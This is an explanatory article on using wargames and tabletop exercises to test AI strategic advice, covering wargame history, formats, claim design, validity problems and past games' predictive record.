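# Wargames and tabletop exercises as tests of AI strategic recommendations

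## What wargames are and why they are proposed as tests of AI advice

A wargame is a structured contest in which players make decisions for opposing sides and see the consequences, without real forces. Armies have used such games for two centuries to train officers and examine plans, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) also lists businesses, emergency services, academics and humanitarians as users. Military staffs have begun to take planning help from language models, AI systems trained on text that can write plans, play roles or judge moves in words. Staffs cannot easily tell whether this advice is good, because they follow one option and never see how the others would have turned out. Some researchers therefore propose using wargames for a newer purpose, testing the advice against an opponent before anyone acts on it.

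Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian civil servant, devised the modern wargame in 1811 on a table with three-dimensional terrain, according to the German armed forces' *Wargaming Handbook*. His son Georg, an army officer, moved play onto accurate maps and in 1824 showed the result, Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), to the king and his generals. The king ordered a set for every regiment. Players gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the pieces as he thought real troops would carry the orders out, rolled dice for casualties, and kept units off the map when the other side could not see them. The rules were slow to learn and apply. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping them and trusting the umpire's judgement, and wargamers still argue over how much to leave to the umpire.

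Current definitions keep most of this design. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as one in which players make decisions, meet resistance, and have to respond to the consequences. It also requires the players to be human, and classes anything in which software makes the decisions as computer-assisted analysis. An older American definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces from a 2006 joint publication, doesn't require human players. It covers a simulation "by whatever means" of an operation with two or more opposing forces. Researchers studying language models mostly follow the looser usage, and call an exercise a wargame even when models are the only players.

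### The main formats

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario. Often nobody plays the opponent, so a weak answer has no consequences and the facilitator moves on to the next part of the story. Rex Brynen, a political scientist quoted by the UK Ministry of Defence, does not consider a scenario discussion a game if it has no adversary and no consequences that build up over time.

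A crisis simulation is a game in which players act as leaders or their advisers during a political or military crisis. Signals and threats matter as much as force. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for example, the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of a nuclear confrontation.

In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and argues that it will succeed, other players argue against it, and the odds of success are based on those arguments. The facilitator limits each debate so that the group can play several rounds and has to deal with the consequences of earlier ones. The format does not need a long rulebook, which makes it useful for sanctions, bargaining and other matters that combat tables do not cover.

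Course-of-action wargaming is a planning step in which staff play a proposed plan against expected enemy reactions, move by move. The UK Ministry of Defence thinks it is probably the most common kind of wargaming in defence. It is the established practice closest to testing an AI system's recommendation, because play starts from an existing plan and aims to find its flaws.

These formats overlap. In *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*, a set of slides from a British defence wargaming school, Selway tells designers to choose a format based on the question they want to answer and to combine formats freely.

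### One turn of a simple game

Suppose an AI system has advised a coalition to escort merchant ships through a blockaded strait instead of negotiating first. Three groups gather to play this out. The Blue cell is the players' own side, here the coalition. The Red cell is the opposing side, the blockading state. The White cell is the staff who run the game. (The colours vary: British doctrine reserves white for diplomats, international bodies and aid organisations.)

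The White cell first tells each side only what that side would know. Blue follows the advice and orders two convoys and four escorts to leave at dawn. Red, in another room, has not seen those orders. It decides to mine the southern channel and deny having done so. The White cell then tells Blue that insurers have withdrawn their cover and half the shipowners refuse to sail. A new event given to the players in this way is called an inject. Blue cuts its plan to one convoy.

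Next, the umpire uses both sets of orders to decide what each move achieves, a step called adjudication. The umpire may be a person, a panel, a rulebook or an AI system. In this game, a table gives a convoy in a mined channel a one-in-three chance of losing a ship, so a five or a six on a die means a loss, and the roll is a five. White staff tell Blue that a tanker is burning, without revealing whether a mine or a missile hit it, and tell Red that the other ships got through. The second turn starts from there, and Blue must decide whether the advice still holds.

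Much of what happened to the plan depended on the people involved in the game. Red's players thought of mines, White's staff thought of insurers, and somebody set the chance of a sinking at one in three. If that person had chosen one in six, only a six would have sunk anything, so the same throw would have left the tanker afloat and the same advice would have looked better.

A designer can also replace the Red cell entirely with scripted injects. NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that this gives the organisers more control. It is a serious drawback in a test of advice, because the opposition's moves are written in advance and no opposing players are looking for the weak point in the plan.

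### Games that teach and games that answer questions

In a 1966 manual for the US Naval War College, Francis McHugh advised designers to build a game either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for a decision. Armed forces still make this distinction. HyDRA, a game developed by German officers and the Bundeswehr in 2022, teaches players to cope with a hybrid attack on a military agency. In contrast, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran games with the US military in 2014 and 2015 to estimate how long the NATO forces then in the Baltic states could hold out against a Russian invasion, and the result was a few days.

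Most games do a little of both, but the second kind needs more planning and staff. NATO Allied Command Transformation asks for a plan that sets out, before the game, which data the staff will collect and how they will analyse them. It also suggests one or two analysts for each team of players.

A test of AI advice is a game designed to answer a question rather than to teach, and the difference matters most for the White cell, the staff who run the game. In a teaching game, they may steer events so that the players meet the intended lesson. If they steer events while testing a plan, they decide for themselves whether it succeeds. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that even nudging outcomes towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

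### AI in military planning

The clearest official statements come from the United States. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, named seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The department has since launched Agent Network with partners including Pacific Command and Southern Command (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*).

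Another programme, Thunderforge, has put planning agents into Pacific Command and European Command, but the evidence on how well they work is poor. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest citing the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that planning teams in an independent trial finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups and produced work at least as good. The digest does not name the testers, and the item promotes an e-book by Scale AI, an AI contractor, so the figure is best read as a company's claim. The reported results also cover only the speed and quality of staff work, not whether the plans would have defeated an opponent.

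The 2026 war with Iran brought AI into operations on a large scale. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a Palantir system called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, describes technologists who built software beside the staff of the command that moves American forces and supplies. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on a tool that aims to offer commanders new target options within seconds, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. These cases involve targeting and logistics, and none shows an AI system advising a government on whether to fight or on what terms to stop, though campaign planning, an explicit aim of Agent Network,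 comes much closer to that.

The January strategy requires adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, so any trial of a new model's advice must either fit into that month or take place when officers are already relying on the model. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the requirement and made assurance (checking that systems are reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it did not name an office to do the checking or direct money to it.

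### The missing answer key

Many AI abilities are easy to mark, since a proof can be checked and a program can be tested. Strategy can also be scored in a game with fixed rules, but a win rate can reflect the scenario as much as the player. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning built on a computer wargame, has 1,208 questions with answers and also reports how often an agent driven by a language model won. In one scenario, the agent won every game against the Blue demonstration opponent and none against the Red one.

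Advice to a government can't be checked against an answer key. If the coalition escorts its ships and war follows, nobody can observe what would have happened had it negotiated first. The advice may have caused the war, or it may have failed to stop one that was coming anyway. A good outcome proves little more, since bad advice sometimes succeeds by luck. People will also disagree about whether a good outcome means an open strait, few deaths, or a government still in office a year later. The opponent is best placed to say how the alternative would have gone, but has a strong incentive to lie.

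Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, group such obstacles under three headings. Representation is the difficulty of writing the situation down. The board game *Diplomacy* has a closed list of legal moves, whereas states can invent new ones and even negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. Inference is the difficulty of finding out what is true when preferences are partly private, actors deliberately misrepresent them, and the options not taken cannot be observed. Specification is the difficulty of defining success for a state that wants security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home, all at once. They call defining success partly a political act, so a tester cannot settle it on technical grounds.

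They also measured how little published work addresses this. They gathered 79,954 records, dated from 2018 to April 2026, from machine learning, AI governance and fields close to statecraft. They picked out candidates with a keyword filter, then used a language model to screen 1,370 titles and abstracts, including 500 that the filter had rejected. They checked the closest matches by hand, which left twelve papers, about 0.015% of the records. Only five evaluate AI on real-world statecraft, and one of those compares human experts with language models in a wargame. The other seven use stand-ins such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*-style games.

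The percentage means little because the pool includes machine-learning research of every kind. The count is more informative but approximate, because the screen covered only titles and abstracts and could not reach classified work, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge. They checked 500 rejected records and found no missed paper of either kind. By the usual 95% bound, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of 0.6%, or several hundred papers out of nearly 80,000 records. They are unlikely to have missed that many, since their filter caught all 17 known relevant papers they tested it on. "A few dozen at most" is probably a safer reading than "twelve", and their point still holds at that number.

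Their own remedy is to break foreign-policy work into small tasks that a tester can check. For a menu of policy options, a tester would ask whether the options are legal, whether the trade-offs are visible and whether the menu includes less escalatory choices. Such checks can catch an option that breaks a treaty, but they can't show how the other side would respond, which a game might do. Players can also return to the same starting position and try negotiating first. The White cell's staff can see Red's aims, which are hidden from Blue, and can question Red's players afterwards. None of this ensures that the game represents the world accurately, because the umpire, rather than real events, determines the outcomes.

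In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test language-model agents that influence decisions. Matlin would not let any game that relies on a language model inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, and denies that a game can serve as one. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NATO Allied Command Transformation had reached a similar view of games in general: they can form part of a validation process but "are not validation tools by themselves". A game is therefore better at exposing a plan's faults than at showing that the plan works. If the escort plan fails because Red thought of mines, the planners have found a fault they can examine and perhaps repair, but if it succeeds, they know only that one group of Red players,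 on one day, did not find a way to stop it.

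## Turning a recommendation into a claim that a game can test

No game can test the statement "this advice is good", because the statement doesn't specify what would count against it. The plan's supporters will treat a win as confirmation and can blame a loss on a harsh umpire or unrealistic Red players. Before play, the tester therefore has to replace the statement with a narrower one that some result could contradict. *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985) similarly advised the US Navy to make a game's objectives as specific as possible, because they determine what information the game has to produce.

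### An invented blockade

In this invented case, an island that imports nearly all its fuel has 40 days' supply left. A larger neighbour has announced that ships need its permission to enter the island's ports, and its coastguard is turning tankers back. The island's government and an allied navy, together called Blue, ask an AI adviser what to do.

The adviser compares two plans. In plan A, allied warships escort convoys of tankers into port. In plan B, Blue negotiates an inspection regime in which neutral inspectors search each cargo for weapons and the neighbour, Red, lets the cleared ships pass. The adviser recommends plan A and gives three reasons: convoys would restore the fuel supply within three weeks, Red would not fire on allied warships, and inspection talks would drag on until the fuel ran out.

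A tester could draw at least four kinds of claim from this advice, and they need very different evidence.

| Kind of claim | In the blockade | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: the plan can fail in a given way | Red can stop the convoys without firing a shot | One run may be enough, if the failure does not come from a fault in the game |
| Response: people playing the opponent tend to respond in a given way | Red players usually harass convoys and rarely fire on them | Many runs, with players who suit the role |
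| Comparison: one plan does better than another inside this game | Under these rules, plan A fails less often than plan B | Paired runs that differ only in the plan |
| Forecast: one plan will do better in the world | A real blockade of this island would end better under plan A | Evidence from outside the game |

The government wants the forecast, which is the claim a game supports least. The usual mistake is to collect evidence for one kind of claim and then report another. For example, the convoys get through in a single run, and a week later somebody reports that convoys work. In 1985, Perla and Barrett were already hearing people in the American defence community say "We proved that in the wargame." They saw games as a source of questions, many of which exercises or analysis could then answer.

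### What each claim needs

The more modest claims in the table have the best support from wargaming theory. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can at best indicate what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, based this on the theorist John Hanley's ranking of kinds of uncertainty. With dice, the odds are known, while in chess the uncertainty comes from the opponent's choices. In war, people often do not know which factors matter or how they connect, so what they learn from a wargame is also conditional, and they need judgement to apply it. Potential flaws in a plan are high on Rubel's list of what games can reliably reveal, along with logistical needs and gaps in command arrangements.

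A response claim needs many runs because one Red team's choice may be a quirk. The runs also need different people, since ten runs with the same Red player are closer to one observation than to ten. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up across games. Its system mostly recorded experts' comments, and organisers kept inviting the same senior experts, so one person's opinion could count several times.

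The players must also resemble the people the claim is about. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data on language models, not on human behaviour in a conflict. Even a thousand such runs would not establish a claim about Red's admirals. They also see much of a game's value in how and why players decide. If Red held its fire in most runs, the result would support the adviser's reasoning only if the players did so because they feared the allied navy, and not because they ran out of time.

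To test a comparison claim, the tester starts both plans from the same situation, with the same rules and umpire. Perla and Barrett would object that nobody can refight a wargame and change only the random numbers, because the players' decisions will also differ. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, make the same point about face-to-face games. Players who turn to inspections after running the convoys will remember what Red did.

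Although this rules out perfect pairs, the tester can still get useful ones by giving the plans to separate groups of similar players, or by having half the groups start with plan B. Rubel himself accepts that simple games played many times have produced sound statistics in experiments on command and control. The number of pairs needed depends on how much results vary from run to run.

Even a clear win in paired runs is still only a result about the game. If plan A beat plan B in all thirty pairs, every pair would share the rulebook's mistakes. Peter Perla discusses this problem in a collection by a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*). When games keep producing the same result, he writes, analysts still have to find out why and relate the reasons to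 the real situation. Some past games did foreshadow real events, but Perla sums up the issue as "Games do not predict—people do". Phillip Pournelle, a wargame designer quoted in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), says a single well-designed game can show "a" future but not "the" future.

Some of the evidence for a forecast therefore has to come from outside the game. *Rolling the Iron Dice* (Perla, Ewell et al., 2019) describes a "cycle of research" that links games to other methods. Analysts estimate what weapons and systems can do, games explore how people act on that knowledge and the gaps in it, and exercises and real operations show how people and equipment perform. In the blockade, the allied navy could rehearse a convoy, and officials could ask shipowners whether they would sail. Both steps would replace assumptions with observations, though neither would prove the forecast.

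One of the adviser's reasons does not belong in a game. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* offers the rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best approach if the answer you want is a number. A logistics officer can calculate from tanker sizes, distances and unloading rates whether convoys could restore the fuel supply in three weeks if nobody interfered.

### Why flaws are easier to show than success

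A single Red response that defeats the plan is enough to establish a failure claim. To certify the plan, a tester would have to show that no such response exists, and no number of runs can do that. Suppose Red has twenty workable responses, only one of which defeats the convoys, and each new group of Red players picks one at random. The chance that ten groups in a row miss it, so that the flawed plan survives every run, is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A real opponent is more dangerous because it searches for the winning response and may have months to find it.

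A failure also gives the tester something to investigate. The Red players might never fire, and instead announce that any shipping company that joins a convoy will lose access to Red's ports, the busiest in the region. If the shipowners then withdraw, the warships have nothing to escort. The tester can check each step, using port records and a few telephone calls to find out how much those companies depend on Red.

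Hanley writes in the working group's collection that games have historically been useful for exposing courses of action that are infeasible or inadequate against an intelligent adversary. Rubel thinks that when umpires rule by judgement, a game can reveal defects in a plan but cannot show who would win, partly because the staff may steer events towards a situation they want to examine. He gives the outcome more weight when fixed rules decide it, provided the rules represent reality well.

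However, a flaw in plan A does not make plan B the better choice, because almost any plan can fail somehow. For example, Red could agree to inspections and then dispute every inspector's nationality until the island's fuel ran out. Both plans need to be searched equally hard for flaws, because a tester who spends a week attacking the convoys and an afternoon on the inspections will find more flaws in the convoys, whichever plan is better.

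### When the flaw belongs to the game

Sometimes a plan fails in a game because of a fault in the game itself. Rubel uses the term "game artifacts" for faults that corrupt the simulation's chains of cause and effect. For example, if an umpire reads the wrong weapons table, every later decision that depends on the ruling is suspect.

A wrong input can make a game poor evidence for a claim. In June 2001, former senior American officials played through a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the president, later told Congress he had learned from the game that the country was unprepared. Perla and McGrady object that the designers assumed each infected person would infect ten others, a rate so high that the outbreak was practically unstoppable. The country may well have been unprepared, but a game that used that rate was poor evidence of how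 unprepared it was.

Luck can also make a plan look weak. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force heavily damaged a larger Blue fleet by rolling five hits in a row, each with a one-in-five chance. The odds of that are about three in ten thousand. Rubel doubts that such a streak fairly represents the factors the rules leave out, such as skill and error, because they would rarely all favor one side.

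Players also distort the results. According to Rubel, they tend to take more risks than real commanders, since nobody dies, no subordinate protests, and nothing happens after the last move. Blue players in Cold War games often lost amphibious groups that they had left in exposed positions. If Blue's player in the blockade sends the escorts close to Red's coast on the final turn and loses them, the loss is better evidence of how players behave on final turns than of how convoys would fare.

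An AI umpire is another possible cause. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI umpires rule again on 378 moves from a scripted exercise while keeping the dice rolls fixed. One of the exercise's published findings was based on only 15 rulings. How often that finding appeared changed with most of the AI umpires and in every repeat run.

Artefacts can hide flaws as well as create them. Perla and McGrady call a game a "sanitary fantasy" when its designers leave out whatever would embarrass their own side, such as weapons that do not work as promised. If the rules assume that every escort is ready to sail, plan A will look safer than it is.

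Rubel tells artefacts from real flaws with a method borrowed from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, which establishes the facts, traces effects back to causes, and then evaluates the means the players used. It helps to go through the game part by part. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, groups the ways games fail by element, including the scenario, the data, the rules and the participants. For the port threat, the tester would ask whether Red really controls those ports, where the figures on shipping companies came from, and why the umpire decided that the owners would withdraw. If the failure disappears once the tester corrects a false input, it was an artefact. If outside evidence supports every step that led to the failure, the flaw is real.

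### Games that look valid

The working group thought the most dangerous games were those whose faults nobody notices. Its 17 members met in October 2017 and split into two teams. One listed the features of well-intentioned games that had helped decision makers, and the other worked out how to build a game that would mislead them. The group hypothesized that the opposite of a valid and useful wargame is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker" into poor decisions, rather than one that is invalid and useless. An obviously bad game does less harm because few people will act on it.

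Downes-Martin and colleagues divided validity into four parts: the sponsor's objectives suit a game and drive its design, the staff run the game as designed, the analysis and reporting are honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. They defined utility separately, by whether people act on the results and whether those actions have an observable effect on national security, and noted that utility can be negative.

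The group called these definitions necessary but insufficient. The last part of validity, the sponsor's acceptance, is the weakest, because a deceptive game deceives by winning that acceptance and so passes easily. Members also disagreed about what makes a game valid. Gil Cardona would call a game valid if the sponsor leaves satisfied that it met its objectives, while Gary Schnurrpusch wanted a factual, credible or plausible foundation. Schnurrpusch's standard is much better for testing AI advice, because a sponsor who already likes the advice will probably be satisfied with any game that supports it.

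The group's most practical rule is that Blue must be able to lose. The group also borrowed a warning from the physicist David Goodstein, who found three risk factors in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The people involved thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group saw all three in wargaming. A test of AI advice makes the first more likely, because it begins with an answer that senior officers may already have endorsed.

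### Writing the claim down first

Perla and McGrady explain that players live through a game's events and are responsible for what happens, so the experience stays with them more than a written analysis would. An officer who has brought a convoy into port will find it easy to believe that the game tested whether convoys can get through. Writing down the claim being tested before play guards against this. Epstein did the same, writing down predictions before the first results and scoring each one afterwards.

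For the blockade, the tester chooses a comparison claim and writes three entries:

- Claim: over six turns of ten days each, under the written rules, plan A fails in fewer runs than plan B. A plan fails if the island runs out of fuel or if warships exchange fire.
- Rival option: plan B, in a version written by diplomats who believe in it, with as much preparation time as plan A.
- Disconfirming result: plan A fails in as many of the paired runs as plan B, or in more.

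The tester also fixes the number of pairs in advance, so that nobody can stop as soon as the preferred plan is ahead. The diplomats are included because the AI adviser described plan B while arguing against it, and may not have described the strongest version. The tester records the port threat on a separate page as a failure claim. If Red's players never try the threat, the claim stays unresolved, because their not trying it doesn't show that it would fail.

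The government has to approve the definition of failure before anyone knows which plan it favours, because the choice is political. Under this definition, an empty fuel depot and an exchange of fire are equally bad, and weighting them differently could reverse the result.

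## What past wargames predicted and what they missed

The government of the blockaded island wanted a forecast. People who defend wargames as forecasts usually point to past games, several of which resembled the wars that followed. They are claiming that wargames have predictive validity, which is how well a game's results match what happens in the real situation it represents. Judging this requires knowing what each game found, what happened afterwards, and whether anyone acted on the finding. The last point matters because a commander who acts on a warning changes the events that would have tested it.

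### The Pacific games at Newport

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly fought Japan in wargames. Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a war with Japan, according to an essay by the naval historian Norman Friedman for the Hoover Institution. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former student who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, said at the college that nothing in the war had been a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Sea History (2020) notes that he was playing to his audience, and another Hoover Institution essay calls the remark part of a myth about the college.

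Nimitz's full remark is a weaker claim than the famous part of it. He said that so many people had played the war "in so many different ways" that nothing surprised them. If officers play a war in enough different ways, some of the games will resemble it and many will not, and nobody in 1935 could have known which games would.

Friedman (2018) makes a stronger case than Nimitz did, arguing in *Winning a Future War* that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turning a battleship navy into one built around aircraft carriers. They showed that combat would use up naval aircraft very quickly, so the US Navy set up programmes to train enough pilots, which Japan failed to do. They also showed that bombs would often put flight decks out of action, and the navy looked for decks that crews could repair quickly. In 1933 the Big Game suggested that a fleet crossing the Pacific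 without seizing island bases on the way was doomed. The Chief of Naval Operations had the war plan revised, and the navy carried out the new plan in 1943–45.

Friedman finds no large submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in any of the games, though such a campaign did great damage in the real war. He thinks the players expected powerful neutrals, above all the British Empire, to limit how either side could fight.

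The 1933 result is the most impressive on this list, but it can't count as a correct prediction. The navy dropped the old plan after the game indicated it would fail, so nobody ever tried it. Jon Scott Logel, who teaches wargaming at the college, argues in a third essay for the Hoover Institution that the games worked by giving officers experience, not by predicting anything. He adds that accounts of them have been "chameleon-like", changing to suit whoever is advocating wargaming at the time. Friedman's book is open to some of that suspicion, since the navy's own history office sponsored and published it. But he went through all the surviving games from the senior course, while most earlier writers had relied on a few.

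### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

In April 1964 the Pentagon ran a game called SIGMA I-64 to examine whether air strikes on North Vietnam could save the government of South Vietnam. The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players and free adjudication, in which umpires decide outcomes by their own judgement.

Blue's players, some of them firm believers in air power, bombed the North heavily. The North withstood the bombing and kept up its pressure on the South. Blue then had to either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present, records that the game ended in "no-decision" and that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, furiously called it rigged. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* also describes a second game that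 September, with more senior players and a similar result.

The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965 and soon sent ground troops. North Vietnam held out, as it had in the game, and American forces left in 1973 without securing the South. China never sent armies into battle the way it had in Korea.

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, trace the same warning about bombing through a series of games from 1962 to 1967. The warning recurred even though the scenarios, rules and players changed, which is better evidence than any single game could provide. Still, their title overstates what the April 1964 game showed. That game was at a stalemate after two moves, which left open whether Blue could win by escalating further. It came to look like a prophecy of defeat only after the United States had lost the war.

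Some officials took the games seriously. In 1964, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was still contemplating air attacks when a recent game had shown them ineffective. CIA Director John McCone also lost confidence in bombing. But LeMay, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy dismissed the games as useless or biased. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, and Ford knew of no effect the games had on planning.

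It is less clear what the game added to what officials could already have known. In March 1964, a few weeks before the game, a small group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks on the same question. They concluded that bombing would not work, because Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, and would meet escalation with escalation. Intelligence officers then sat on several of the game's teams, and the umpires used their own judgement to decide outcomes. The game may therefore have repeated an opinion that experts already held, and if so, those experts deserve as much credit for its success as the game does.

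### Desert Crossing

In June 1999 US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, gathered more than 70 officials for Desert Crossing, to consider how to manage Iraq after Saddam Hussein. According to an archive record at the Hoover Institution, it was a seminar in which the command's staff presented a draft plan for the participants to discuss. That makes it closer to a tabletop exercise, though most accounts call it a wargame.

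The resulting report warned that removing Saddam could set off a power struggle between rival groups, split the country along religious and ethnic lines, and provoke its neighbours. It added that restoring order might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or subservient to outsiders. After the 2003 invasion, Iraq had an insurgency and a sectarian war.

*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) introduces the declassified Desert Crossing documents and describes what happened to the plan. General Anthony Zinni, who had led the command in 1999, said that he called his old headquarters before the war to recommend Desert Crossing and found that the staff had "never heard of it". His account needs some qualification, because the first invasion plan under his successor still called for 385,000 troops, close to the 400,000 in Desert Crossing. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then insisted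 on a smaller force and approved 240,000 fewer troops than Zinni had wanted.

The war did not test the forecast, because Rumsfeld changed the force. The participants had assumed 400,000 troops and still foresaw trouble, but the invasion used fewer than half that number. The war therefore cannot settle whether Zinni or Thomas Blanton, director of the archive that obtained the report, drew the right lesson. Zinni thought a larger force could have flooded the towns and villages early. Blanton said in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that Iraq might have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops there.

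### Cygnus and Covid-19

In Exercise Cygnus, held in Britain over three days in October 2016, ministers and officials responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. Its report found that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. This general warning proved correct when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, by which time officials had carried out only some of the recommendations.

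The exercise did not test the most important decision ministers faced in March 2020, which was whether to close schools and businesses to stop the spread of Covid-19. It began in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, when the virus had already spread widely, so participants practised coping with mass illness. The public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

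### Ukraine, February 2022

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Marine Corps University spent four days wargaming the opening of such an invasion. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) compared the game with the situation on the war's fifth day. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played the opposing forces.

The game's ground war closely matched the real one. In both, Russian forces broke out of Crimea, pushed past Kharkiv towards the Dnieper river, and held back much of their firepower, apparently hoping for a quick surrender. The air war did not match. The game's Russian players aimed all their early strikes at Ukraine's aircraft and air defences, and by the third day they had nearly wiped out Ukraine's air force while losing 30 to 40 aircraft of their own. In the invasion, Russia spread its strikes over many kinds of target, and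 on the fifth day Ukraine was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day.

That error also weakens the game's correct predictions. In the game, Russia's ground forces advanced with strong support from aircraft that nobody could challenge, while the real army reached similar positions without such support. The game therefore got the armies' positions roughly right, but partly for the wrong reasons. A planner who relied on it for the second week would have expected Russian aircraft to dominate the fighting.

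Lacey and colleagues also graded the game generously. They list two main differences between the game and events on the ground, but note that the players had discussed both. They write that almost everything so far had either happened in the game or come up in conversation. Players discuss many possibilities over four days, so having mentioned an event is weak evidence of predicting it. There is also no baseline to compare the game against. Russian troops had been massing on those borders for months, and an officer with a map might have predicted several of the same lines of advance without a game.

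The university had designed the game to teach students, so no government acted on it. Lacey and colleagues warn against using wargames to predict, but that warning is easily forgotten. The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War*, which describes a follow-up game a month into the war, opens by calling the first game "remarkably prescient" about Russia's major combat movements and doesn't mention there that the air force survived. More usefully, a group of RAND researchers who had spent years running games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states met in mid-2022 to review recent events in the war (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*). They could use the war to test their assumptions about the Russian army but not their forecast, because Russia had not attacked the Baltic states.

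### Why these cases give no hit rate

The share of successes among the cases above doesn't show how often wargames predict correctly. Calculating that rate would require the number of games that could have turned out to be right, which nobody knows. Suppose governments play 300 games about possible crises in a decade, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of resembling later events by luck. On average, fifteen will look prescient, and people will write about those. Japan's game before the Battle of Midway, for example, is famous largely because Japan lost the battle.

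Counting the relevant wargames is difficult even for a single war. *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq* (Pollack and Indyk, 2002) describes a game that the Brookings Institution held five months before the invasion of Iraq, in which former senior officials played out American decisions during such a war. A fair count for Iraq would include this game, Desert Crossing, and every classified game on the subject.

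Secrecy distorts the sample further. Desert Crossing was declassified in 2004 and released in 2006 through a freedom of information request, when the occupation of Iraq was going badly. People have much more reason to request a game's files when events have made it relevant than when it warned of a disaster that never came.

Many findings are also too vague to score. The Desert Crossing participants agreed that the United States would not intervene without coalition support except in dire circumstances, such as the use of weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 it invaded Iraq with Britain and a few other allies, while France and Germany objected. Whether the prediction was correct depends on what the participants meant by a coalition. Warnings that something "may" happen cannot be scored at all, because no outcome contradicts them.

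Heeded warnings, by contrast, can make the record of wargames look worse than it is, because they are hard to verify. SIGMA's warning could be checked because the US government bombed North Vietnam anyway. If a government drops a bad plan because of a game, no disaster follows to confirm the warning, and critics can claim that the plan would have worked. The real record of wargames could therefore be better or worse than the famous stories suggest.

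### Forecasting conflicts that had already ended

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, avoided most of these problems by using real conflicts whose outcomes they knew. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting the parties' decisions. He chose six conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, and hid identities in the descriptions where necessary. Participants picked from a fixed list of possible decisions for each conflict, so the accuracy of random guessing was known in advance.

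The unaided judges, most of them students, read about a conflict and chose from a list the decision they thought most likely. The game theorists received the same material by email and had no time limit. Each role-player read a description of one role, then read about the conflict and met the people playing the other roles. In the nurses' dispute, for example, two managers and two union negotiators bargained for half an hour and had to accept a mediator if they had not agreed by then. Each group then matched its decision to one on the list, and Green counted that as its forecast.

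| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demanding financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposing a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players seeking a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company deciding on new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board and a controversial drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
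| A nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
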